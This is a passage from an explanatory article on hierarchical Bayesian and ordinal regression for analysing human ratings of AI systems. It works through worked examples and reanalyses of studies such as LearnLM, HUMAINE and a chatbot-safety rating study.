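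Suppose a developer would ignore any average preference smaller than 0.2 in either direction. With the full model and a flat prior, the probability is 0.24 that the preference lies in this range and 0.76 that people prefer A by more than 0.2. The study therefore provides some evidence of a difference large enough to matter to the developer, but does not establish one.

Even if the mean score had been exactly zero, the 95% interval would run from −0.42 to 0.42, and the probability of a negligible difference would be 0.65. To fit the whole interval between −0.2 and 0.2, the study would need about 54 raters, 90 participants and 270 pairs, four and a half times as many of each as in the original design.

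The probability that A is preferred can't support a claim of equivalence, however large the study. *Indices of Effect Existence and Significance in the Bayesian Framework* (Makowski, Ben-Shachar and colleagues, 2019) compared several measures on 36,000 simulated datasets with 20 to 100 observations each. When there was no real effect, sample size did not affect this kind of probability, but it strongly affected the share of the posterior inside the region of practical equivalence.

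Evaluators should choose the range based on the decision they need to make. *Bayesian Hodges-Lehmann tests for statistical equivalence in the two-sample setting* describes a common default from the psychologist John Kruschke of 0.1 standard deviations in either direction, which is half of a conventional small effect. For single scores in the worked example, this would be about 0.14 points. But a developer can't tell from a default whether a preference of that size matters for the product. Evaluators should also fix the range before they see the results, because a wide enough range would make almost any two systems count as equivalent.

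Leaving out the groups also makes false claims of equivalence more likely. When the mean score is zero, the model that treats all 180 scores as independent gives a probability of 0.94 that the difference is negligible, while the full model gives 0.65.

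## How should rating scales and side-by-side choices enter the model?

The calculations so far treat every step on a rating scale as the same size, but raters may not. On a five-point scale, someone might move readily from 3 to 4 but save 5 for exceptional answers. Such ratings are *ordinal*, meaning they have an order but no known distances between them. In other evaluations, raters choose which of two systems did better. The participant, pair and rater terms work for both kinds of data, but the model needs a different last step to turn their sum into a rater's answer.

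### The cumulative model

The *cumulative model* assumes that a rater forms an impression on a hidden continuous scale. *Cut-points* divide this scale into sections, one for each score, so five scores need four cut-points.

Syiem and Velloso (2026), in *Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions*, explain cut-points with a bell curve of impressions that has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If 10 percent of scores are 1, the lowest cut-point is −1.28, because 10 percent of the curve lies below that value. If another 15 percent are 2, the next cut-point is −0.67, with 25 percent of the curve below it. To complete the example, if 30 percent of scores are 3, 30 percent are 4 and 15 percent are 5, the other two cut-points are 0.13 and 1.04.

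Suppose these scores are for system B, and impressions of system A are 0.5 higher on average. The cut-points stay where they are and the curve moves up. The probability of each score is

P(score = k) = Φ(cₖ − η) − Φ(cₖ₋₁ − η)

where cₖ is the cut-point between scores k and k + 1, η is the average impression, and Φ(z) is the share of the standard bell curve below z. The probability that A gets a 4 is Φ(1.04 − 0.5) − Φ(0.13 − 0.5) = 0.70 − 0.35 = 0.35.

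| System | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B (average impression 0) | 10% | 15% | 30% | 30% | 15% | 3.25 |
| A (average impression 0.5) | 4% | 8% | 23% | 35% | 30% | 3.78 |

The *ordered probit* model uses a bell curve, while the *ordered logit* model uses a logistic curve and usually gives similar results. The software estimates the cut-points and the difference between systems together.

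In a hierarchical version, η is the sum from the earlier model for separate scores:

η = Pᵢ + Tᵢⱼ + Rₖ + (β + pᵢ + tᵢⱼ + rₖ) × x

The average score α is no longer in the model because the cut-points already set the general level. The residual standard deviation is fixed at 1, so β is now in units of that standard deviation instead of points on the rating scale.

The preference scores in the worked example need one more restriction. There, β is the general level, so shifting unrestricted cut-points could offset any change in β, and the data couldn't determine its value. Analysts can prevent this by making the cut-points symmetric around zero, so that +1 begins as far above zero as −1 begins below it. The seven scores then need three distances instead of six separate cut-points. Symmetry is a reasonable assumption if raters don't know which system is which and see them in random order.

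### How raters shift and stretch the scale

A lenient rater needs a weaker impression to give any particular score, which is equivalent to lowering all the cut-points by the same amount. A rater who is lenient by 0.5 would give B the same mix of scores that an average rater gives A.

Leniency cancels on the hidden scale when the same rater scores both systems, but it may not cancel in the raw scores. A rater who is lenient by 1.0 would give A an average of 4.58 and B 4.24. That gap is 0.34 points, compared with 0.53 for an average rater, because the lenient rater's scores are crowded near the top of the scale.

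Other raters use the ends of the scale less often. Suppose a cautious rater's cut-points are all 1.5 times as far from zero as an average rater's. The cautious rater gives B a 1 or a 5 only 9 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for the average rater, and scores A just 0.39 points higher than B. This rater sees the same difference between the systems as everyone else but reports a smaller difference in scores.

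Raters can share one set of cut-points, with a shift and a stretch for each rater, both partially pooled. This is more practical than estimating separate cut-points for every rater, which in the worked example would mean estimating 72 quantities (six cut-points for each of 12 raters) from 180 scores.

### What can go wrong with a linear model

Liddell and Kruschke (2018), in *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models*, surveyed articles in three psychology journals that mentioned Likert scales, a common name for ordered rating scales. Every article that analysed ordinal data treated the scores as ordinary numbers. Liddell and Kruschke show that this can detect differences that don't exist, hide real ones, and reverse the order of two groups. Averaging several ordinal ratings doesn't solve the problem.

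All three errors can occur with the cut-points above if opinions vary more about one system than about the other. Suppose impressions of B have a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 1, which gives B a mean score of 4.24, while impressions of A have a standard deviation of 2.

| A's average impression (B's is 1.0) | A's mean score (B's is 4.24) | Error from comparing mean scores |
|---|---|---|
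| 1.0 | 3.83 | False alarm: B looks better, but the averages are equal |
| 1.2 | 3.96 | Reversal: B looks better, but A's average is higher |
| 1.7 | 4.23 | Miss: the systems look equal, but A's average is much higher |

Very bad impressions of system A lower its mean score a lot, but very good ones can't raise any score above 5. In a tutorial on ordinal models, Bürkner and Vuorre (2019) list unequal spread in impressions as one of three reasons why treating ratings as ordinary numbers can lead to errors. The other two are unequal steps between ratings and scores that don't follow a bell curve.

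A cumulative model alone doesn't fix this example. If it assumes the same spread for both systems, it will also favour B in the first two rows, so it needs a separate spread for each system. Even then, the answer depends on the assumed bell curve, since nobody can observe how far impressions extend beyond the top cut-point. The mean scores also reflect a real difference, because A gets a 1 or a 2 between 12 and 20 percent of the time, against 5 percent for B. A developer who mainly wants to avoid bad conversations might reasonably choose B in every row.

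Some statisticians defend the linear model. *When to use ordered categorical regression?*, a post on Andrew Gelman's statistics blog, recommends coding ordered categories as numbers in many cases because this is often good enough and the results are easy to interpret. For example, "A scored 0.5 points higher" is easier to explain than "A's average impression was 0.5 residual standard deviations higher". Jones (2021) notes that linear regression often loses little when a scale has five or more levels, but also cites evidence that it can cause serious errors.

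The two approaches usually give similar results when most scores fall in the middle of the scale. With the cut-points above, raising the average impression from 0 to 0.5 adds 0.53 points to the mean score. Further increases of 0.5 add 0.45, 0.34 and then 0.22. A straight line fits the first increases well, but near the top of the scale the same increase adds less than half as much.

A linear regression on seven-point scales, such as the one in *LearnLM*, is easiest to defend when few scores are at the ends. In the worked example, only about 9 percent of scores would be −3 or +3 if they roughly follow a bell curve, so a linear model should work well. The news summaries that Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish reanalysed are a harder case, because most raters tended to give the top score of 7.

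Researchers have not settled whether to treat the steps on a rating scale as equal. Syiem and Velloso reviewed 94 papers from a 2024 conference on human-computer interaction and found that 319 of 527 statistical tests on ordinal data assumed equal steps, while only ten analyses used a cumulative model. Some researchers may have thought they avoided this assumption by using the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, a common choice for paired ratings. That test doesn't assume a normal distribution, but it ranks the differences between scores, which treats the steps as equal.

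A cumulative model needs the same group terms as a linear one, including random slopes for raters. In the worked example, leaving them out would do far more harm than treating slightly unequal rating steps as equal.

### Choices between two systems

When people choose between systems, a simple win rate can mislead because it depends on the opponents. The *Bradley-Terry model* gives each system i a strength λᵢ and sets

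P(i beats j) = λᵢ / (λᵢ + λⱼ)

If systems X, Y and Z have strengths 9, 3 and 1, X beats Y in 75 percent of comparisons, Y beats Z in 75 percent, and X beats Z in 90 percent. The model can predict the last figure even if nobody has compared X with Z. However, it assumes that all the systems fit on one scale, so it can't represent a cycle in which X usually beats Y, Y usually beats Z and Z usually beats X.

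With θ as the logarithm of λ, the formula becomes a logistic regression on the difference in θ:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − θⱼ))

*Hierarchical logistic regression in Stan* (2015) gives a rule for reading such coefficients when probabilities are near 50 percent, which is to divide by four to get the approximate change in probability. A difference of 0.4 therefore means a win rate of about 60 percent. The rule fails for large differences. For example, a difference of 2 means a win rate of 88 percent, but the rule would give 100.

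Davidson's extension adds ties. If η is A's advantage over B and ν is the tendency to call a tie, then

P(A wins) = e^η / Z, P(tie) = ν / Z, P(B wins) = e^−η / Z

where Z = e^η + ν + e^−η, so that the three probabilities add up to one. With η = 0.3 and ν = 0.22, A wins 58 percent of comparisons, B wins 32 percent and 10 percent are ties. If ν rises to 3.71, A wins 23 percent, B wins 13 percent and 64 percent are ties. A wins about 1.8 times as often as B in both cases, but the second question would need many more comparisons to show it, because most answers are ties.

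With only two systems, η can be the same sum as in the model for preference scores, β + pᵢ + tᵢⱼ + rₖ. However, β now describes a rater with average taste rather than the average over all raters. In a probit version with β = 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1 for raters' tastes, a rater with average taste would choose A 69 percent of the time, but raters as a whole would choose A only 64 percent of the time.

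### HUMAINE and differences between groups of people

In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) applied a hierarchical version of Davidson's model to HUMAINE, a study by Prolific, a company that recruits research participants. The study compared 28 language models using 23,404 participants in the United States and Britain, recruited from 22 groups defined by country and by age, ethnicity or political affiliation. Each participant chose a topic and sent every message to two unnamed models at once. After at least three turns, the participant judged the models on four specific qualities and chose an overall winner, with ties allowed.

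For each question, every language model has a baseline skill θ and a set of adjustments for groups of people. Its advantage in one comparison is

η = (θ_A − θ_B) + (u_A − u_B) / √3

Here u_A is the sum of A's adjustments for the participant's age group, ethnic group and political group. Dividing by √3 keeps the combined spread of three adjustments about the same as the spread of one. The model partially pools the adjustments, and the prior for their standard deviation has a mean of only 1/12, or about 0.08. This prior favors estimates in which groups mostly agree, so we need clear evidence to conclude otherwise.

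Petrova and colleagues then adjust the results to match the census, a step called *post-stratification*. Suppose a language model's adjustments are +0.3 for people under 35, zero for those aged 35 to 54 and −0.3 for those aged 55 and over. These cancel in a sample with equal numbers in each age group. If the three groups make up 30, 30 and 40 percent of the population, the weighted average is −0.03, and the model's skill falls slightly. Repeating this for every posterior draw carries the uncertainty through to the final ranking. Post-stratification can't correct for other differences between people who join Prolific and the rest of the population, such as education, which the analysis leaves out.

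The model has no term for individual participants. This would be a serious omission in most of the studies described so far, but it probably matters little here. Each comparison involved five questions, so the 119,890 judgements come from just under 24,000 comparisons, or hardly more than one per participant.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, since superseded, ranked first overall, with a 95.6 percent probability of being the best of the 28 models. An earlier release, Prolific's *HUMAINE*, covered 27 models and put that probability at about 97 percent. Many of the lower-ranked models were too close to tell apart.

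Rankings varied most by age. A model's rank in an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those aged 55 and over. In Britain, it fell from second among the younger group to tenth among the older. Some of this variation must be noise, since closely matched models can easily swap places, but noise also affects the political and ethnic rankings, so it is unlikely to explain why age made nearly twice as much difference.

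The share of ties also varied by question, from 10 percent for the overall winner to 65 percent for trust, ethics and safety. Petrova and colleagues suggest that the models may be similar in trust, ethics and safety, or that ordinary conversations rarely give people a reason to judge these qualities. A high tie rate is therefore weak evidence that the models are equally safe.

### Severity, consistency and use of the scale

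Educational testers have long had to compare students whose essays went to different markers. Their main tool is *item response theory*, which estimates the ability of the people taking a test and the difficulty of its questions together. The *many-facet Rasch model* adds the markers. In the version that Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish applied to AI-written summaries, the probabilities of two neighbouring scores satisfy

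log(Pₖ / Pₖ₋₁) = quality − difficulty of the criterion − severity of the rater − the rater's threshold for k

Suppose the criterion and the threshold are both zero and a summary has a quality of 1. A rater of average severity choosing between two neighbouring scores picks the higher one 73 percent of the time, and a rater with a severity of 1 picks it 50 percent of the time. The thresholds are the cut-points between scores, and a rater whose thresholds are far apart gives mostly middling scores.

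The adjustment changed the ranking of the 19 sources of summaries, which included people and language models. In the raw averages, a model called T5 came first among the AI systems, followed by one trained on human-written summaries of the same kind of article. After the adjustment, two models trained with human feedback moved ahead of both, and of the human-written summaries. The raters who scored one of the two feedback-trained models were severe and tended to avoid the ends of the scale.

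There are reasons to be cautious about the new ranking. Most raters scored all 19 summaries of any article they worked on, so the raw averages should already have cancelled much of their general severity. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish also fitted the model to each source separately, because a joint version didn't work. A rater who disliked one system's summaries could therefore look severe on that system, and the correction might remove a genuine opinion. The two researchers describe their results as a proof of concept.

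Aczel, Theis and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons*, model reliability instead of severity. Each rater r has a quality q between 0 and 1, which is the probability of making an informed choice instead of tossing a coin:

P(r prefers i to j) = q × λᵢ / (λᵢ + λⱼ) + (1 − q) / 2

If careful raters prefer i to j 75 percent of the time, a rater with q = 0.5 prefers i only 62.5 percent of the time. The model gives less weight to raters whose choices look random.

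Aczel and colleagues tested the method by repeatedly drawing new panels from the raters in a study and checking how often the panels picked the same winner as a reference ranking. One of their datasets compares 28 image-compression models and includes both raters who had passed checks of their eyesight and screens and raters who had not.

| Data | Right winner, ordinary Bayesian Bradley-Terry | Right winner, with rater quality |
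|---|---|---|
| Image compression, screened raters | 98.9% | 99.9% |
| Image compression, unscreened raters | 23.6% | 61.4% |
| Image compression, all raters | 75.3% | 99.3% |
| HUMAINE | 97.4% | 98.5% |

Modelling rater quality made the winner much easier to find when some raters were careless, but made little difference otherwise. It hardly changed the rest of the ranking. Both methods picked the same winner from each full dataset, so the benefit was that a new panel would find it more reliably. Aczel and Theis worked for Mabyduck, a company that sells this kind of evaluation and paid for the image-compression study.

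This model estimates each rater's quality from their agreement with the consensus, so when it is used to compare AI systems, a rater with unusual taste can be scored as careless. If older people prefer different language models, as HUMAINE suggests, older raters on a mostly young panel could look unreliable. The model also treats comparisons as independent given each rater's quality. It has no random slope for taste, so it can't replace the rater term in the worked example.

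*Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (Mignemi, Martinková and Paganin, 2026) combines many of these features. The model lets raters differ in their severity on each criterion, in how well they tell good from bad, and in which scores they favour. A separate parameter captures each rater's consistency as the variance of their severity from one subject to the next. The model also allows a rating to depend on the quality of the previous subject, and allows raters to improve with practice or tire.

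Mignemi and colleagues' main test used ratings of smells. One hundred people each judged 10 of 58 odours on four criteria, including pleasantness and familiarity. The researchers compared models using WAIC, which estimates how well a model would predict new data (lower is better). A simpler model scored 11,159. Letting raters' severity vary between odours, and odours vary between criteria, lowered this to 9,660. Adding the effects of order and practice lowered it only to 9,646, so nearly all the improvement came from the particular combinations of rater, odour and criterion.

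In the odour study, each rater judged each odour on four criteria, so the model can separate a rater's particular liking for one odour from the residual, which isn't possible in the worked example. An AI evaluation that asks several questions about every conversation could do the same, if the questions measure the same underlying quality.

The richer model also changed the study's conclusions about its raters. Their ability to tell odours apart improved with practice, from 0.86 on the first odour to about 1.10 on the eighth or ninth, where 1 is roughly the average. Early ratings therefore carried less information, which is a reason to give raters some practice and to vary the order. The previous odour seemed to strongly affect some people's ratings, but the credible intervals for this effect included zero. In a second dataset, from a clinical exam with 30 candidates, the model identified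 one rater who was less consistent and less able to tell candidates apart than the rest of the panel.

Such detailed models need a lot of data from each rater. For small panels, Mignemi and colleagues recommend giving each rater's parameters a separate prior instead of estimating a shared distribution. This can describe the raters on a five-person panel well, but it doesn't estimate how much raters in general differ.

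## How have AI evaluations used the method, and what did they find?

Researchers at Google have used hierarchical regression to compare AI tutors and to study how people judge the safety of chatbot conversations. Others have used it to assess a chatbot's replies to signs of suicide risk and to measure whether language models help beginners with laboratory work. Most of these studies report only the hierarchical result, so readers can't see how much the method changed the findings. But the researchers who ran the laboratory trial also analysed its main outcome with a simple test, and the two estimates point in opposite directions.

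### The LearnLM evaluation

*LearnLM* describes a tutoring model that Google built from Gemini 1.5 Pro and tested in late 2024 against GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the original Gemini 1.5 Pro. Newer models have since replaced all four, but the paper describes its design and statistics in enough detail to examine them closely. An earlier Google report, *Towards Responsible Development of Generative AI for Education* (Jurenka, Kunesch and colleagues, 2024), used seven benchmarks, some automatic and some with human judges. The LearnLM evaluation concentrated on whole conversations and side-by-side comparisons.

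The researchers wrote 49 scenarios, each with a subject, a learning goal, a type of learner, a first message and a plan for the conversation. In one, a bored high-school student has to discuss the skull in *Hamlet* in class the next day but keeps changing the subject and arguing with the tutor. Tutors and other education experts played the learners. Each acted out a scenario twice, once with LearnLM and once with a rival system, in random order and without knowing which was which. Each conversation had at least ten messages.

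A separate group of experts then read the transcripts. They used a seven-point scale to score each tutor on 29 statements, such as "The tutor does not give away answers too quickly". They also answered five questions comparing the two tutors, each with seven options ranging from the first being much better to the second being much better.

The paper's overview of the design lists 186 participants and 248 raters, but its detailed descriptions list 168 and 228. The difference matters little for the statistics, because each participant contributed six or seven conversation pairs on average under either count.

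The participants produced 2,360 conversations, or 1,180 pairs, and about three experts reviewed each pair. The paper also reports 10,192 expert assessments, far more than three per pair, but that total probably counts questionnaires. Each expert filled in three per pair, one for each conversation and one for the comparison, so three experts per pair would make about 10,600 questionnaires. Each rater therefore compared about 15 pairs, as in the worked example.

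Because the same people appear repeatedly, the researchers used hierarchical regression to avoid "artificially inflating our certainty". An appendix describes the model in words, which amount to two equations:

comparative score = average preference + participant effect + scenario effect + residual

rubric score = average for that tutor + participant effect + scenario effect + residual

The researchers fitted a separate linear regression for each question or rubric category. The averages had normal priors centred on the middle of the rating scale, and the standard deviations had half-Cauchy priors. The researchers ran four chains, discarded the first 1,000 draws of each as warm-up and kept the next 2,000, which gave 8,000 draws for each result. They checked R-hat and the effective sample size, and reported the posterior mean with a 95% highest density interval.

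On average, the raters preferred LearnLM to GPT-4o by 31 percent, to Gemini 1.5 Pro by 13 percent and to Claude 3.5 Sonnet by 11 percent. If 100 percent stands for the strongest possible preference, these figures correspond to 0.93, 0.39 and 0.33 points on a scale from −3 to +3. LearnLM also had the highest average of the four models in every rubric category.

The same appendix describes the settings for a regression on the participants' own impressions. In that regression, participants were more willing to use a tutor again if they thought it was warm or competent. The regression also treats the tutor as a random effect, but the study had only four tutors, too few to show much about how tutors in general differ.

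### What the LearnLM model includes and leaves out

The paper calls both groups of people "participants". When experts score transcripts, the participant effect is presumably the effect of the rater. The paper doesn't mention a separate term for the person who played the learner or a term for the conversation pair. These are inferences from the written description, because the paper doesn't print the model's formula.

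Leaving out the pair does little harm because each pair belongs to a single scenario, so the scenario term absorbs most of the variation between pairs, as the participant term did in the worked example. Leaving out the person playing the learner matters more. Most participants acted out several scenarios, so they are crossed with scenarios, and the scenario term can't account for similarities among one person's conversations.

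How much this matters depends on the number of people. The paper also describes a smaller study that compared LearnLM with Gemini 1.5 Pro on medical topics. Eighteen medical students held 290 conversations, and nine physicians who teach medicine rated them, with a median of three reviews per conversation. The next table applies the worked example's variance components to both designs, assuming that each of the three main comparisons used a third of the pairs, that everyone contributed equally, and that scenarios don't differ.

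| | LearnLM, one comparison | Medical study |
|---|---|---|
| Raters | 228 | 9 |
| Participants | 168 | 18 |
| Conversation pairs | 393 | 145 |
| Comparative scores | 1,180 | 435 |
| Standard error, all groups included | 0.065 | 0.222 |
| Standard error, participants left out | 0.060 | 0.199 |
| Standard error, no groups | 0.041 | 0.068 |

Leaving out the participant term lowers the standard error by about a tenth in both designs. The scenario term, which the researchers did include, could matter much more. If preferences varied between scenarios with a variance of 0.20, this would add 0.20/49 = 0.0041 to the variance of the mean, nearly as much as all the other sources together. The standard error in the main study would rise from 0.065 to 0.091, and adding scenarios would then narrow the interval more than adding raters.

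Under these assumptions, the main conclusions hold, because even the smallest preference, 0.33 points over Claude 3.5 Sonnet, is more than three standard errors from zero. A t-test would have led to the same conclusions, so the hierarchical model probably changed only the width of the intervals. The researchers don't report a simpler analysis for comparison.

The medical study's finding is less robust. The physicians preferred LearnLM's teaching by 6.1 percent, or about 0.18 points. That is 2.7 standard errors if the 435 scores are independent, but only 0.8 if they vary as in the worked example. The real variances may well be smaller than in that example. The paper emphasises that the physicians preferred LearnLM on all five comparative questions, but the same nine people answered all five, so the agreement between questions is weaker evidence than it seems.

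Unlike the comparative scores, the rubric scores need random slopes to capture raters' tastes, and the paper doesn't mention any. If the model had none, the intervals for the rubric gaps between tutors would be too narrow, possibly by a factor of two as in the worked example. LearnLM's lead on the rubric is therefore weaker evidence than the raters' direct preferences.

If the researchers put all three rivals into one regression, even the comparative scores may need an extra term, because a single effect per rater would assume that someone who leans towards LearnLM leans by the same amount against every rival. The paper doesn't say whether they did this or ran a separate regression for each rival, which would avoid the problem.

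### When participants and raters disagree

The people who had talked to the tutors preferred LearnLM to GPT-4o but had no substantial preference between LearnLM and the other two tutors. They were less impressed by LearnLM than the people who read the transcripts.

In May 2025, *Evaluating Gemini in an arena for learning* also found that participants and raters disagreed. It compared GPT-4o and four newer models, all since superseded, using a bank of 49 scenarios. Participants ranked Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT-4o equally for helping them reach their learning goals, but raters judging the same conversations clearly ranked Gemini first. One educator said of ChatGPT-4o, "As a lazy student, I'd have loved it", but thought it was a poor tutor.

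A random effect for each person can't resolve this kind of disagreement, because it accounts for differences among people doing the same rating task, and these two groups had different tasks. The participants judged how it felt to be taught, while the raters judged the teaching. Combining their scores would give an average that describes neither, so the researchers were right to report the two groups separately.

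The arena paper reports scores on its 25-item rubric with 95% credible intervals, as in the LearnLM evaluation. Its rankings come from a Bradley-Terry model, with bootstrap confidence intervals calculated by repeatedly resampling the data. The methods section doesn't specify the regression behind the credible intervals, or whether each expert's assessments were kept together in the resampling. If they weren't kept together, the intervals for the rankings wouldn't account for variation between experts, who gave about 21 assessments each.

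A rough calculation suggests that Gemini 2.5 Pro would still come first. Excluding ties, raters judged it the better tutor in 82 percent of its comparisons with GPT-4o, 74 percent with OpenAI o3, 71 percent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 61 percent with ChatGPT-4o. The five models form ten pairs, so each pair would have about 430 assessments if the researchers divided them evenly. If those assessments were independent, the 61 percent would have a margin of error of about 4.6 points. A design effect of 4.2, as in the worked example, would widen the margin to about 9.5 points and put the lower end of the interval at 51.5 percent. The lead over ChatGPT-4o would then be barely established, but the leads over the other three models would still be clear.

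### Comparing groups of raters

Hierarchical regression makes a larger difference when the question is about the raters. In *Intersectionality in AI Safety*, Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2024) studied whether people of different ages, sexes and ethnic groups disagree about which chatbot conversations are safe. Their dataset has 101,286 ratings of 1,340 conversations in which testers tried to provoke an early-2020s chatbot into unsafe replies. Each conversation had 60 to 104 raters.

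In one conversation, a user suggested looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot replied cheerfully. Of 104 raters, 61 called the reply unsafe and 35 called it safe. Among White raters, 36 percent found it unsafe, compared with 70 percent of Black raters, so a panel with more White raters could have judged it safe.

A preprint of the study, *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023), explains how the researchers collected the ratings. Two panels of 96 people from the United States and India judged 990 of the conversations. A third panel of 104 Americans, balanced by ethnic group, sex and age, judged the other 350. After the researchers removed 31 unreliable raters, 252 remained, who gave about 400 ratings each on average.

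Each rater answered a list of questions about the chatbot's last message. If any answer was "unsafe", the overall rating was unsafe. If none was "unsafe" but at least one was "unsure", the overall rating was unsure. The researchers treated the overall rating as ordered from safe through unsure to unsafe and fitted a Bayesian ordered probit model. The model included random intercepts for raters and conversations, and terms for ethnic group, sex, age, education and the phase of data collection.

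The intervals for differences between ethnic groups are wide despite the many ratings. Each rater belongs to only one group, so the precision depends on how many people each group contains, and the study had 24 Asian, 30 Black and 48 White raters. The estimated difference between Black and White men in the first phase is −0.19 on the hidden scale of impressions, with a 95% interval from −0.73 to 0.36. The split over the lynching conversation therefore doesn't reflect a clear general difference, although Black raters did react more strongly than White raters to the conversations in the third phase.

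Homan and colleagues argue that ordinary regression and analysis of variance can't handle such overlapping groups, but they don't report what those methods would have found. The design effect gives some idea. If two ratings by the same person had an intraclass correlation of only 0.1, the design effect for a comparison between groups of raters would be 1 + 401 × 0.1, or about 41, and a standard error that ignored the raters would be more than six times too small. For example, the model estimates that being a woman raises South Asian raters' tendency to call conversations unsafe by 0.50 more than it does for White raters, with an interval from −0.07 to 1.08. With that correlation and no rater term in the model, the interval would have run from roughly 0.41 to 0.59, which excludes zero.

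The main finding is that sex and ethnic group combine in ways that neither shows alone. The model's central estimates give these chances that a typical first-phase conversation gets an unsafe rating:

| Rater | Estimated chance of an unsafe rating |
|---|---|
| White man | 9% |
| White woman | 12% |
| East Asian woman | 3% |
| South Asian woman | 33% |

These figures come from adding the published coefficients and converting the sums into probabilities. The multiples that the researchers quote need more care. The preprint reports that East Asian women are 53.5 percent less likely than White men to call a conversation unsafe, but the published coefficients imply a reduction of about 70 percent. The 53.5 percent figure seems to come from exponentiating a single coefficient, which would give an odds ratio in a logit model but not in a probit model.

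The researchers also report that Indigenous raters with no more than a high-school education were 3.12 times as likely as White raters to call content unsafe. The study had only ten Indigenous raters across all education levels, and the interval for this estimate runs from 0.79 to 15.71. Under the model, the probability that the ratio is above 1 is 94 percent. The researchers call this a clear link, which overstates weak evidence for one result among dozens.

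### Do raters differ in more than leniency?

Experts had also graded how harmful 656 of the conversations were, which let Homan and colleagues test whether raters differ in how strongly they react to harm. They gave each rater a random slope for severity and compared how well different models predicted the ratings. For each rating, they took the logarithm of the probability a model gave it when fitted without that rating, then added up the results. This sum is the *expected log predictive density*, and values closer to zero are better.

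| Terms in the model | Expected log predictive density |
|---|---|
| Demographic terms and severity | −26,553.5 |
| The same, plus combinations with ethnic group | −26,547.6 |
| Demographic terms and severity, plus a severity slope for each rater | −26,514.2 |
| All of these | −26,510.0 |

Letting each rater react differently to severity improved the fit by 39 points. Adding the combinations with ethnic group, the main subject of the paper, improved it by only 6. The researchers don't give standard errors for these differences, so the smaller gain could be noise. The larger gain suggests that individual raters respond differently to the same increase in harm, which a model with only random intercepts can't represent.

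The ethnic combinations may still matter, even though adding them produced only a small gain. The measure tests how well a model predicts one more rating from a person who has already given hundreds. The model can estimate that person's general tendency from those earlier ratings, so their ethnic group and sex add little. A fairer test would leave out all of one person's ratings and predict them from the demographic terms alone.

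A much bigger gap in the published results is probably an artefact of missing data. On the full dataset, adding demographic terms to a model with only rater and conversation effects appears to improve the fit score from −56,412 to −47,374. But 44 raters didn't report their ethnic group, and standard software drops ratings with missing information. The score is a sum over ratings, so dropping some of them moves it closer to zero. The total shrank by 16 percent, and about 17 percent of the raters had missing data, so dropped ratings could account for nearly all of the apparent gain.

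The largest models also took days to run without parallel computing, and fitting often failed to converge. The researchers recommend large and varied panels for future studies. If money is short, they prefer to use more raters for each conversation and have each person rate fewer, which agrees with the earlier calculations for the worked example.

The suicide-risk study by Judd and colleagues also shows how much raters can differ. Judd and colleagues had clinicians play five fictional clients to test OLMo-2-32b, an open-source language model from 2025. Each client disclosed seven risk factors one at a time, in an order that varied between clients. After each reply from the model, the clinician marked whether it acknowledged the risk, expressed empathy, encouraged the client to seek help, named a specific resource and invited further conversation.

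The researchers fitted a hierarchical logistic regression for each of these five features. The models are not Bayesian, because they were estimated by maximum likelihood, which finds the parameter values that make the data most probable. Clinicians marked an invitation to continue in 14 percent of replies, and the odds of an invitation fell by 84 percent between the first message and the seventh.

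Clinicians varied widely. For invitations, the variance between clinicians was 2.01 on the log-odds scale, a standard deviation of about 1.4. If a typical clinician had a 10 percent chance of seeing an invitation in a reply, a clinician one standard deviation higher would have a 31 percent chance, and one a standard deviation lower about 3 percent. Some clinicians may have been stricter than others, but some may also have received warmer replies, because each clinician wrote their own messages and judged the replies to them. The study can't separate differences in strictness from differences in the replies because only one person judged each reply.

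This variation also affects what the headline figures mean. After a client mentions self-harm without suicidal intent, the reported chance of an invitation is about 5 percent in the first reply and 0.8 percent in the seventh. These figures match the model's equation with the clinician and statement effects set to zero, so they describe a typical clinician judging the reply to a typical statement, although the researchers call them population averages. Averaging over clinicians and statements that vary as much as the model estimates would give about 11 percent and 2.5 percent, which is still a steep decline but makes invitations less rare than reported.

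Maximum likelihood gave unreliable estimates in the models for empathy and general encouragement, because nearly every reply had both features and there were very few negative cases. One coefficient in the model for general encouragement was 234, with a standard error of more than six million, and the estimated variance between statements was zero in both models. The researchers warn readers about these two models. A Bayesian fit with a weakly informative prior would have kept the coefficient within a believable range. The study doesn't include a version without clinician effects, so their influence on the main result is unknown.

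### When the model changed the estimate

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran a randomised trial with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. They gave 77 of them access to language models and the internet, and the other 76 the internet only. Everyone could attempt five laboratory tasks over eight weeks. Staff measured success by fixed criteria without knowing who had used a language model, so the data are not ratings, but they are repeated measures because each person has a result for every task.

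The main outcome, chosen before the trial, was completing three core tasks. Four people with language models (5.2 percent) and five people without them (6.6 percent) did so. The *risk ratio*, which is the success rate with language models divided by the rate without them, was 0.79. Hong and colleagues compared the two rates using Fisher's exact test, which works with small counts. The one-sided p-value was 0.759.

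This comparison provides little evidence because only nine people finished. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40 percent with language models and 19 percent without. One more success with language models and one fewer without them would have changed the risk ratio from 0.79 to 1.23.

After seeing these results, Hong and colleagues fitted four Bayesian models to all five tasks. Two used each task's totals, and two used individual results with a random effect for each person's skill. One model of each kind estimated the benefit of language models separately for each task, and the other partially pooled it across tasks. They chose the partially pooled model of individual results because it predicted left-out data best.

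| Outcome | Analysis | Risk ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core tasks | Direct comparison | 0.79 | 0.24 to 2.62 |
| Core tasks | Hierarchical model | 1.32 | 0.69 to 2.35 |
| A new task of a similar kind | Hierarchical model | 1.42 | 0.74 to 2.62 |

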